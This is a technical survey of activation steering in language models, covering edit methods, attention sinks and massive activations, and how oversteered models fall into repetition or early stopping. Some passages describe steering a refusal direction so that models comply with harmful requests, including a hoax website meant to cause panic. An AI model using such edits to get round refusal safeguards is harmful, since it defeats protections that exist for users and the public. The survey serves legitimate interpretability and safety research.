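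With a threshold of 4 and a target of 8, both methods move a projection of 0 to 8 and leave a projection of 6 unchanged. Just below the threshold, the target method makes the larger change, moving 3.9 to 8, while the mirror method moves it only to 4.1. A tiny difference in the original projection can therefore determine whether the target method makes a large edit or none. Far below the threshold, the mirror method makes the larger change, moving −4 to 12.

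Herbster and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that best restored the desired trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. On Llama, all three methods, including uniform addition, raised honesty to about 62–77 out of 100, with coherence at 87–89.

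The side effects differed more. Uniform addition lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks even at its chosen strength, while the mirror method preserved them best. In conversations of 5 or 10 turns, uniform addition repeated sentences and phrases the most, and the target method was in between. The mirror method repeated them the least, at a level close to that of an unsteered honest model in the honesty test. The comparison with an unsteered model is important because repetition also builds up in long conversations without steering.

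When the target method steered Llama toward honesty, benchmark scores fell because activations from ordinary questions often lay near or below the honesty threshold. The method treated these neutral tokens as dishonest and moved them to the target. The classifier had seen only honest and dishonest answers, so its threshold was not set to put neutral text on the honest side. The mirror method also treated neutral tokens as dishonest, but it moved those near the threshold only slightly.

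The target method had a stronger effect than the mirror method on MASK, an honesty benchmark. It raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, while the mirror method raised it to 75.5%.

Minimum clamping also leaves high values alone but did no better than ordinary clamping. This need not conflict with the results above, because the two methods use different thresholds. Minimum clamping moves every token below the target level, and an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so it edits nearly all of them. Herbster and colleagues' threshold lies between two groups of answers, so it leaves more tokens unedited. Their experiments don't show whether the benefit comes from leaving those tokens alone or from adjusting how far the others move. Adding a fixed vector only below the threshold would help separate the two.

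### Direction and length

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that edits should rotate activations, changing only their direction, because normalization discards their length before each block. Rotation also avoids the need to tune a steering strength to each layer's activation norms, because a given angle changes the direction by the same amount whatever the activation's length.

Adding a vector along a direction v affects the next block as a rotation would, because the block's input is normalized. For example, adding a vector of length 8 to a perpendicular activation of length 15 turns the activation by 28°, and after normalization the block receives the same input as it would from a 28° rotation. Vu and Nguyen therefore treat adding and ablation as special cases of rotation. Adding can't turn an activation past v, however large the added vector is, and ablation always leaves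 the activation at 90° to v.

Their own method can rotate activations to any angle in a fixed plane that contains the feature direction and a second chosen direction. Using a refusal direction as the feature direction, they asked Qwen2.5-7B to create a hoax website that would cause panic. The model refused when they steered to 20° and complied at 200°. At 300° it called the request unethical and offered a website about recognizing misinformation instead.

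Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether length is irrelevant, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. For each of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, they trained simple classifiers to recognize the concept from the full activation, its direction alone, or its length alone. For movie-review sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the accuracies were 88.5%, 88.4% and 47.9%, respectively. Across all combinations, removing length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy from length alone never exceeded 58%.

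Direction therefore carries nearly all the information that these classifiers can use. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* similarly reports that, in interventions on eighteen models, behavior depended on the direction of activations and not on their magnitude.

Aparin and Gaintseva then compared six ways to steer, using the same difference-of-means vector for each.

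| Operation | Same final cosine for every token? | Original length kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a fixed vector | No | No |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | No | Yes |
| Add an amount calculated for each token | Yes | No |
| Rotate to a fixed cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | No | Yes |
| Rotate to a fixed cosine, then multiply the length by β | Yes | Only if β = 1 |

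The amount calculated for each token is α = γq/√(1 − γ²) − p. Adding it is equivalent to clamping the projection to γq/√(1 − γ²), which rises with the length of the token's remainder. At γ = 0.7, the addition makes an activation that was perpendicular to v 40% longer.

The last operation isolates the effect of length, because changing β leaves the direction the same. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The task columns show the average change, in percentage points, in the behavior that steering was meant to increase.

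| Cosine γ | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task, same length | Task, 20% longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, the longer activation had the lowest perplexity of the four lengths tested in all 70 comparisons, so keeping the original length is not always the safest choice. But perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal value, which means the model was badly damaged, and the task result was worse than at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.3, which already gives most of the benefit, the extra length made almost no difference. There is therefore little practical reason to lengthen activations.

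The table also gives rough context for the Eiffel Tower threshold. Adding a vector with half the norm of a perpendicular activation produces a cosine of 0.45 with that vector, which is in the range where perplexity begins to climb steeply. The layers and directions differ, so the match may be partly accidental.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when an activation's length is fixed, a concept that takes up a large share of it leaves less capacity for other information. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the entire activation by 1.2 doesn't change the concept's share. Normalization also removes the factor before the next block's computation, so the extra length can matter only in the residual stream, where it makes later layers' contributions relatively smaller. If those layers respond badly to an unnatural direction, reducing their influence could lower perplexity.

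Two of their other comparisons show that length isn't the only cause. Adding a fixed vector gave similar results whether or not they restored the length afterward. They also compared two length-preserving methods matched for average cosine. At high strength, rotating every token's activation by the same angle raised perplexity much more than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length.

In the second comparison, the methods distribute the change among tokens differently. Adding a fixed vector turns long activations less than short ones. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation can be far longer than the rest. If it is 20 times as long as a typical activation, a vector that turns a typical activation perpendicular to it by 45° turns the first token's by less than 3°. Rotation by a fixed angle turns the first token's activation as far as any other. If the perplexity tests edited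 every position, rotation may have done much of its damage at that token.

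## How edits disturb attention and attention sinks

In many language models, the first token is an attention sink and also has a massive activation, which makes its vector far longer than those of other tokens. An edit could disturb both. It can change which tokens a head attends to by altering queries and keys, and what the head reads from those tokens by altering values.

### How massive activations form

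*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward blocks, write extremely large values into a few coordinates of certain tokens. The values stay in the residual stream because the next blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the values by adding others of similar size and opposite sign. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the values appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31.

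The early feed-forward block strongly amplifies one direction in its input. If x is the normalized input and s is that direction, the output in an affected coordinate is roughly

λ (s·x)²

where λ is a large constant. In 4,096 dimensions, x has a length of 64. An input with a cosine of 0.5 to s gives (s·x)² = 1,024, while an input with a cosine of 0.02 gives 1.6. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they all become large together and in nearly fixed ratios.

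The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are all 1, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns its activation toward s. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary entry in first position in seven models, and at least 98.4% of the entries developed massive activations in each model. Periods and line breaks can develop them too, because in early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

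Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations emerge within a single layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). From that layer on, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. Attention sinks appear one layer after the massive activations.

### From a massive activation to a sink

Normalization gives the first token nearly the same key in every prompt. Suppose two of the first token's 4,096 activation coordinates are 3,000 and 1,000, and the others are about 1. RMSNorm turns the two large values into 60.7 and 20.2, and the others into 0.02. The normalized vector then contains almost no information about which word came first. The key is a fixed matrix times this vector, so it hardly varies between prompts. During training, a head can learn queries that match this key, which gives the first token a high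 attention score whatever the text is about.

An attention sink is useful when a head has nothing relevant to attend to. The head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. If it puts most of its weight on a sink token whose value vector contributes little, it adds little to the residual stream.

Induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) examined three induction heads in GPT-2 that put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token in ordinary text. When Li gave models a random sequence followed by a copy of it, induction heads moved most of their attention to the matching place in the original sequence.

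Massive activations are a common way to produce sinks, but models can learn other ways. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed how the models normalize activations. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
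| Extra step after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The last two models have far smaller activations but still have sinks. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues added a gate that lets each head scale down its output depending on the current activation. This nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations, with little effect on perplexity. This supports the idea that sinks let a head contribute nothing, since heads with another way to do so developed almost no sinks.

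A model can therefore learn to work without sinks, but one that already relies on them may still fail if an edit suddenly removes them.

### The sensitivity of the softmax

Small changes in scores can move a large share of a head's attention. Suppose the sink has a score of 6 and twenty other tokens each have a score of 2. The sink's share is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20e²) = 403 / (403 + 148) = 73%

If an edit lowers the sink's score by 3, the sink's share of attention falls to 20 / (20 + 148) = 12%. The other tokens' combined share rises from 27% to 88%.

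If the sink's value vector is close to zero and the other values are unchanged, the head's output becomes 3.3 times as large. A head that was nearly inactive now adds a mixture of values from twenty tokens to the residual stream, none of which it had attended to strongly. The same change in many heads could disrupt later layers, even if each head's output would be normal in some other context.

The effect of moving attention also depends on which tokens receive it. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add a constant B to the attention scores of instruction tokens, which multiplies their softmax numerators by e^B. They prove, in a simplified model of rule-following, that this boost makes it harder for other text to override the instruction. Too large a boost leaves too little attention for facts that the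 answer needs.

In a small network trained on logic problems, setting B to 2.5 multiplied the numerators by about 12 but lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Guardieiro and colleagues also tested the method on 15 tasks with language models and report that it avoided the loss of fluency they saw when steering hidden activations. A large, uniform push toward relevant tokens can therefore leave the text coherent. Steering vectors usually aren't designed to favor relevant tokens, so they lack this protection.

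### Removing massive activations

Li tested how removing massive activations affects trained models. In each of three models, Li clamped the three coordinates with the largest values throughout the residual stream, either to zero or to their median at each layer. The table shows the effects.

| Model | First token's share of attention | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 54.7% → 55.0% | 3.8 → 8.3 |
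| Pythia-410m | 64.0% → 71.3% | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% → 4.9% | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Clamping three random coordinates instead raised cross-entropy by at most 0.18. The earlier clamp made Llama do worse than uniform guessing, which would give a cross-entropy of 11.8 over its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

When clamping removed the attention sink in Llama, the attention that had gone to the first token spread widely. The entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84, equivalent to going from an even split among 4 tokens to one among 47. Attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed.

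This experiment can't establish that losing a sink causes collapse, because the other two models, GPT-2 and Pythia, kept their sinks and still lost most of their ability to predict text. Massive activations must therefore do something else that these models need, and the same may be true in Llama. The evidence is also limited because the clamp changes all positions at every layer and Li tested only eight sequences.

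Li suggests that sinks also limit how much attention can amplify differences between tokens. Li measures this with the Kreiss constant, a bound on the temporary growth that can occur when the same attention pattern is applied repeatedly. In Llama, clamping raised the constant from 1.41 to 7.44, which is about the level of randomly shuffled patterns. A disturbance at one token might therefore spread more strongly to others once the sinks are gone. But the calculation covers only attention patterns, not the values, the feed-forward blocks or the residual stream.

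Milder changes to sinks can be harmless or even useful. Shi and colleagues weakened the sinks by masking some of the coordinates that normalization amplifies most before the attention block. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points without further training. *BOS Summary* (2026) makes the activation of the beginning-of-sequence marker, usually the first token, depend on the input. In vision-language models, this reduced attention to the marker and moved much of it to the prompt.

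Models also differ in how much they depend on massive activations. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that suppressing them does not harm every model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes another modification, applied during training, that suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted. A drop in massive activations or sinks is therefore not enough to predict that a model's text will get worse.

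### Attention rerouting

Steering can move attention without removing any massive activation. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this for edits to the queries alone, where the mathematics is simple. If they replace a query q with q + λr, where r is a steering vector for the queries and λ is its strength, the score of token j changes by λ(r·kⱼ)/√dₖ. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter. The gap between the scores of tokens a and b changes by

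λ r·(kₐ − k_b) / √dₖ

The edit changes how the head divides its attention between the two tokens unless r is perpendicular to the difference between their keys. Suppose token a's score starts 4 higher than token b's, which gives a 55 times as much attention. If each unit of edit strength reduces the gap by 1, token a gets only 2.7 times as much attention at a strength of 3.

Luo and colleagues define a head's focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention without steering. In texts of about 250 tokens, this set contained fewer than 30. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward power-seeking and compared attention with and without steering, for every head and each generated token. At a steering strength of 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of these comparisons, and at least 25 points in 10%. The losses grew steadily with steering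 strength.

Some of the model's errors fit this pattern. One math question gave the price of a pizza as $15, and the steered model replied that the price was missing. At a steering strength of 5, the model answered 53% of 100 GSM8K questions correctly, and in 11% of its answers it wrongly claimed that information was missing. The unsteered model answered 75% correctly and never made this claim.

To reduce the damage, Luo and colleagues find the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens. They remove these directions from the steering vector only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the score gaps most.

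Luo and colleagues report that this correction makes the drop in performance on unrelated tasks 5 to 7 times smaller while retaining more than 95% of the steering effect. In the Llama model, the average score on four benchmarks was 59.6 without steering, 26.6 with the original vector and 55.5 with the corrected one, so the drop was about 8 times smaller. In Gemma-9B-IT, it was 4.6 times smaller.

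They also tested the two parts of the vector separately, steering only the selected 20% of heads toward truthfulness. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which focus tokens lost at least 10 points of attention.

| Vector | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on other tasks | Focus tokens lose attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | not applicable |
| Original | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
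| Part they keep | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part they remove | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The kept part provides nearly all of the gain in truthfulness with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. At the same length, the removed part provides a slightly smaller gain, but accuracy on other tasks falls to 28.2. Vector length alone therefore can't explain the drop in accuracy.

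This kind of steering does need to reroute some attention, because editing a query can affect a head only by changing its attention weights. When Luo and colleagues removed directions covering just 20% of the ordinary variation in keys, the steering effect largely disappeared. Their final method works better because it still lets attention move among the focus tokens.

Rerouting also does more damage in long texts, where more irrelevant tokens compete for attention. In a test of finding a fact hidden in other text, accuracy with query steering was 99.5% for texts of about 1,000 tokens but 72.6% for texts of 16,000. At the longer length, accuracy was 88.2% with the corrected vector and 97.8% without steering.

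Luo and colleagues showed this only for edits to queries. A residual-stream edit changes queries, keys, values and the inputs of feed-forward blocks at once, and they leave that case to future work. They also don't analyze sinks separately. A sink receives so much attention that it would usually count as a focus token, so the measured losses could include attention moving away from sinks as well as from relevant words.

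### Steering through the value pathway

An edit to the residual stream can have a strong effect even if attention patterns stay fixed. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a difference-of-means vector at every position to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them comply with harmful ones.

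At each generated token, they ran the model without steering and stored all its attention weights. They then ran it on the same text with steering, but used the stored weights. Steering could still change the values and the feed-forward blocks, but not which tokens each head attended to. In a separate test, they froze the values in the same way and let the attention patterns change. They also removed the steering vector's direct contribution to the values or to the feed-forward blocks, but kept its indirect effects through earlier layers.

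| What they froze or removed | Average loss of steering success |
| --- | --- |
| Changes in attention patterns | 8.8% |
| Changes in values | 64.0% |
| Direct contribution to values | 47.0% |
| Direct contribution to feed-forward blocks | 45.2% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the tests overlap and one pathway can depend on another. Llama complied with 85% of harmful requests under ordinary steering, 70% with unsteered attention patterns, and 25% with unsteered values. Cheng and colleagues also traced the connections that contribute most to the steering effect, and almost none of them led into queries or keys.

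The reason that attention patterns can matter so little is that the edit adds the same vector to every token. If normalization scaled all tokens equally, each value vector vⱼ would gain the same extra vector u. The head's output would then be

Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + u) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + u

because the weights aⱼ sum to one. The head would pass on u in full whichever tokens it attended to. Cheng and colleagues call this extra output a steering value vector, and they translated it into words with the unembedding matrix. For one head in Gemma, the result was words similar to "forbidden". In some cases, these vectors had a clear meaning when the original steering vector did not.

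In a real model, normalization reduces the added vector more for tokens with longer activations, so a sink with a massive activation passes on very little of it. If the sink's activation is 20 times as long as the others, the earlier head that puts 73% of its attention on a sink outputs only 0.73/20 + 0.27 = 31% of the added vector it would output without a sink. If the sink's share of attention falls to 12%, the figure rises to 89%. A sink can therefore reduce an edit's effect on a head's output, and weakening the sink would make the same edit stronger. This follows from the formula, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure it.

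The two studies' results are compatible, because query steering has to work through attention patterns, while a residual-stream edit can also work in other ways. Luo and colleagues also measured damage to unrelated tasks, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured whether steering still changed refusal. A residual-stream edit could produce its intended effect mainly through values and some of its unwanted effects through changed attention patterns. Cheng and colleagues also studied only one behavior, at a steering strength that worked well, so their results don't show what happens in an oversteered model.

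### Long runs of one token

Text itself can trigger the circuit that creates sinks. A language model asked to repeat one word many times often stops after a while and writes something unrelated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to how the model recognizes the first token.

In Llama 2, the first attention layer produces a distinctive output for the first token, which attends only to itself. A few neurons in an early feed-forward block respond to this output by adding very large values to the token's activation. The token then becomes an attention sink for later heads.

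In the first attention layer, a long run of one repeated token produces nearly the same output as that token alone. The model represents position by rotating queries and keys, so every copy of the token has the same value vector in that layer. If a head attends equally to 4 earlier tokens and 500 copies of "poem", 99.2% of its attention goes to the copies, and its output is almost what it would be if "poem" were the only token in the text. Yona and colleagues prove that the two outputs converge as the run grows, even when the attention scores are unequal, as long as the scores remain bounded.

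The same neurons therefore respond to the repeated tokens. The activations of these tokens grow almost as long as the first token's, and the tokens receive a similar amount of attention. When Yona and colleagues set the output of these neurons to zero, the activations became much shorter for both the first token and the repeated ones. They largely prevented the failure with a targeted correction to the circuit, without reducing performance on other tasks. They also found similar mechanisms in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

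This could further degrade the output of a steered model that is already writing strings such as "E E E E E", since a long enough string would create many extra sinks. An edit at a middle layer can trigger this process only by changing the text the model generates. Yona and colleagues also studied models that fail to keep repeating a word, so their mechanism doesn't explain how a generation loop starts.

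### Whether steering breaks sinks

The idea that steering causes collapse by breaking attention sinks is inferred from two separate results, and no published experiment appears to show it. Clamping massive activations in Llama-3-8B destroys both its sinks and its predictions, and editing queries can move attention away from important tokens. Neither experiment shows that a strong residual-stream edit weakens sinks, or that weakened sinks make the text incoherent.

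Adding a vector to the residual stream at a middle layer is unlikely to destroy the sink's massive activation directly. That activation formed several layers earlier, and its norm may be so large that the added vector hardly changes its direction. In that case, the sink's key stays almost the same, while the queries and keys of ordinary tokens change much more.

One effect of these changes is flatter attention. If the added vector is perpendicular to an ordinary activation and half as long, normalization reduces the original part of the activation to 89% of its former size. The original parts of each query and each ordinary key shrink by this factor. In the example with twenty competing tokens, the sink's score falls from 6 to 5.4 and the other scores fall from 2 to 1.6. The sink's share drops only from 73% to 68%. If the added vector were as long as the activation, the share would drop to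 56%.

The Eiffel Tower vector worked at about half the activation norm and produced gibberish not far above that, so flattening alone probably has too small an effect. A larger loss would have to come from the steering vector's own contribution to the scores. Adding the vector changes ordinary tokens' keys much more than the sink's key, so this contribution can favor ordinary tokens, but it can also favor the sink, depending on how the vector lines up with the head's queries and keys.

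Rotation is more likely to damage a sink directly, because it turns the first token's activation as far as any other token's. If that activation starts at a right angle to the steering vector and an edit rotates it to a cosine of 0.5, the original part of the sink's key shrinks to 87% of its size. If the query and the other keys stay fixed and the steering vector contributes nothing to the sink's attention score, that score falls from 6 to 5.2, and the sink's share of attention falls from 73% to 55%. At a cosine of 0.7, the share would be 33%. A weaker sink may therefore explain some of the damage from rotation in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, though they didn't measure attention to the first token.

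Researchers could test the idea with the method of Cheng and colleagues. They could steer a model strongly enough to produce gibberish, then repeat the run while restoring only the first token's normal share of attention in each head. If the text became fluent again, the loss of the sink would be a cause of the collapse. If the text stayed incoherent even after they restored all attention patterns, the main cause would have to be in the values, the feed-forward blocks or the final conversion to words.

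## How a disturbed state turns into repetition or early stopping

A disturbance to normalization or attention acts within a single forward pass, but a long answer takes hundreds of passes. If a steered model writes a strange word, that word stays in its input for the rest of the answer. If steering continues at every token, the model has to recover from the word while its activations are still disturbed. A minor error in one prediction can therefore ruin the rest of the answer.

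### Two ways an answer collapses

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines failures in open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It sets numerical criteria for two types of failure. In repetition collapse, the model starts repeating a token or phrase and doesn't recover. In truncation collapse, the answer ends too early.

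In experiments on seven behaviors relevant to alignment, collapse set in abruptly. Some behaviors were more vulnerable than others, and vulnerability also depended on whether the model was steered toward or away from the behavior, so steering strength alone doesn't determine when a model collapses.

*Model vs. User* (2026) steered models toward one of two competing values in conversations and found a similar asymmetry. In every model tested, steering toward security produced loops that ran until the token limit, while steering toward self-direction left the text fluent. For universalism and power, the direction that failed depended on the model, so the meaning of the concept can't be the only cause of the asymmetry. Both Llama models collapsed when steered toward universalism, but Qwen got worse when steered toward power.

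A disturbed state can cut an answer short by making the model more likely to produce the special token that ends it. This end token competes with ordinary words at every step. If it has a 0.1% chance at each step, an answer has an 82% chance of getting past 200 tokens. If an edit raises the end token's logit by about 3, its chance rises to about 2% per step, and the answer's chance of getting past 200 tokens falls to 1.8%. A model can still write a good sentence after a strange word, but it can't recover from an end token because the answer stops there.

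If adding a steering vector raises the end token's logit, subtracting the vector may lower it. Adding the vector would then cut answers short, while subtracting it would let them run on, which could contribute to the asymmetry between directions.

A short answer isn't necessarily a sign of collapse. Vitenko tested the edits that shortened mathematical reasoning by letting Qwen3-1.7B work on 387 questions until its answer had stopped changing, then continuing from the same text in several ways. Returning the answer at that point gave an accuracy of 39.5%. Continuing normally gave 53.2% and took 2,388 more reasoning tokens. Continuing with steering gave 53.0% and took only 588 more, so the steered model was still doing useful reasoning in its shorter continuation.

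### Summaries at increasing strength

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied collapse in a practical writing task, summarizing chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their difference-of-means vectors targeted topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5.

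Quality fell substantially in every model at steering strengths above 2 or below -2. In their summaries, the models first invented facts that suited the steering target, then at higher strengths repeated words closely associated with the steering vector. Steering sentiment led to invented facts more often than steering readability, probably because a summary can become simpler without changing its facts. A summary with invented facts can still be fluent, so counting repeated words wouldn't detect the problem.

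Toxicity was the hardest property to induce. In Llama 8B, quality dropped markedly at edit strengths above 1, but toxicity did not rise until the strength reached 2. Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training counteracts the edit until the edit pushes activations out of distribution, at which point the model often repeats toxic keywords in a loop.

Larger models stayed coherent at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Adding an instruction to the prompt that asked for the intended behavior also reduced the strength needed. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift average sentiment by roughly 0.5, but 0.5 was enough when the prompt asked for the same sentiment.

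### When the context loses influence

There are three main explanations for how a disturbed state leads to a loop:

- The next-token distribution stops depending on the context, so the same token wins at every step.
- The model repeats something by accident, and its copying circuits make further repeats more likely.
- Edited states accumulate in the key-value cache and disturb later tokens more and more.

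Researchers have tested context loss and cache effects in steered models, but most evidence about copying comes from unsteered models.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the prompt stops affecting the output at very high steering strength. Greedy decoding then repeats one token over and over. Sampling does the same only if that token has nearly all the probability. If the token has a 30% chance at every step, the chance of ten copies in a row is about six in a million, so the output will usually be a jumble of words. At 99%, the chance of 50 copies in a row is 61%.

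The keyword loops in Braun and colleagues' summaries resemble this limit, as does "Since Since Since", an example from *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) of what steering at constant strength can produce. But loops may start well below the strength at which the context becomes irrelevant, because the Eiffel Tower vector produced gibberish while most of the original signal remained.

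A partial loss of context can be enough to cause a loop of several words. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding and its next token depends only on the last one. If it always writes "tower" after "the", "is" after "tower", and "the" after "is", then once it writes "the", it will repeat "the tower is" forever. More generally, such a model enters a loop as soon as any token appears a second time. A model that uses more of the text can write "the" many times and continue differently each time.

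Random sampling should break loops like this if the alternatives keep reasonable probabilities. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tested nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, at a temperature of 0.7. The sampling had an inconsistent effect on degenerate output, and the paper concludes that the decoding method alone can't prevent collapse. This suggests that one continuation often becomes very likely, but it doesn't show whether the edit causes this directly or the repeated text does.

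An edit might also cause repetition by making the model uncertain. *A Coin Flip Per Token* suggests that steering suppresses the most likely continuations, so the model falls back on repeating itself. This fits earlier findings that unedited models sometimes repeat themselves when they are uncertain how to continue. Weaker signals after normalization could have a similar effect by shrinking the gaps between logits, but this has not been tested.

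### Repetition reinforces itself

In unedited models, a phrase usually becomes more likely each time it appears. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) called this the self-reinforcement effect and found that it is stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Greedy decoding always selects the most likely token, so it tends to produce sentences that are prone to loops.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating "Answer is A" in a prompt raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. In the same experiments, ten repeats made a sentence much more likely in every model tested, and reinforcement began even when the copies shared only one token.

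A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of repeating a phrase each time it could do so. If that chance never changes, ten repeats in a row have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose the chance rises to 70% after the first repeat, 85% after the second, and 95% from then on. The probability of ten repeats is then

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 21%

The first repeat is equally likely in both cases, but reinforcement makes the long run of repeats more than 200 times as likely. After the third repeat, the model produces 19 more on average before it stops.

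If this feedback is present, an edit only has to make the first accidental repeats more common, not sustain a loop by itself. If the chance of a repeat is 0.1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 10% chance of containing at least one. At 1% per token, the chance is 63%. This feedback could help explain why collapse is abrupt, since a modest change in the rate of accidental repeats can greatly increase the number of answers that enter a loop.

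These experiments inserted the repeats by hand, but *Penalty Decoding* (2023) also found self-reinforcement in text that models generated normally. The effect was strong under greedy decoding and weaker under random sampling.

The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. In one model, the word that would dominate a loop became more frequent before the loop began. The researchers then inserted the word "purple", which had not occurred in the conversation. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

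### How induction heads copy text

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same continuation will follow. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a text in which "The cat sat" appears early on and "The cat" appears again later. The copying takes three steps:

1. In an early layer, another head attends from each token to the one before it. This adds information about "cat" to the residual stream at "sat".
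2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the keys of tokens that followed an earlier "cat". The head therefore attends to "sat".
3. The head copies information about "sat" into the current token's residual stream, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next word.

An attention head that copies what followed earlier matches is useful in ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur. It can also reinforce a loop, because every repeat adds another match. Suppose each matching token has an attention score of 5, and 50 other tokens have a score of 1. With one match, the head puts 52% of its attention on the matching token. With two matches the share rises to 69%, with five to 85%, and with ten to 92%. The head's contribution to predicting the next word in the loop grows even though its weights haven't changed.

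Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, located induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B by giving it random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times. They scored each head by how strongly it attended to the matching positions in earlier copies. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads while the model judged whether strings such as "XHXH" contained a pattern. Disabling three or more of these heads, out of 1,024 in the model, reduced recall on strings with a pattern by about 76%.

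This result doesn't show that induction heads cause loops, because a model can recognize a pattern without getting stuck repeating it. Work on "induction head toxicity", summarized in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), supports a causal role more directly. In that account, induction heads dominate the logits, so other heads have little influence, and probability quickly concentrates on the copied token.

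### Repetition neurons

Feed-forward blocks also contribute to loops. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before a loop began with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the activation of the leading ones kept rising as the repetition continued. Most were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle of the network.

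Hiraoka and Inui then tested whether these neurons cause repetition. They set the neurons to zero from the point where a loop had begun, which reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Adding 1.0 to the neurons' values while the models were writing normal text produced more loops. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the edit. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying in general rather than particular words.

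Adding 1.0 to randomly chosen neurons also made many texts repetitive, though less effectively. Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that unstable internal states contribute to repetition too. This is some of the closest evidence that an arbitrary disturbance can lead to a loop without supplying the repeated content. But the experiment edited only individual neurons, and it didn't test whether induction heads sustained the loops.

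Doan and colleagues compared induction heads and repetition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling repetition neurons in late layers reduced pattern recognition by up to 60%, while disabling those in the middle layers did much less harm and still reduced repetition. They suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. Disabling each component caused similar losses, which is consistent with this order but doesn't prove it.

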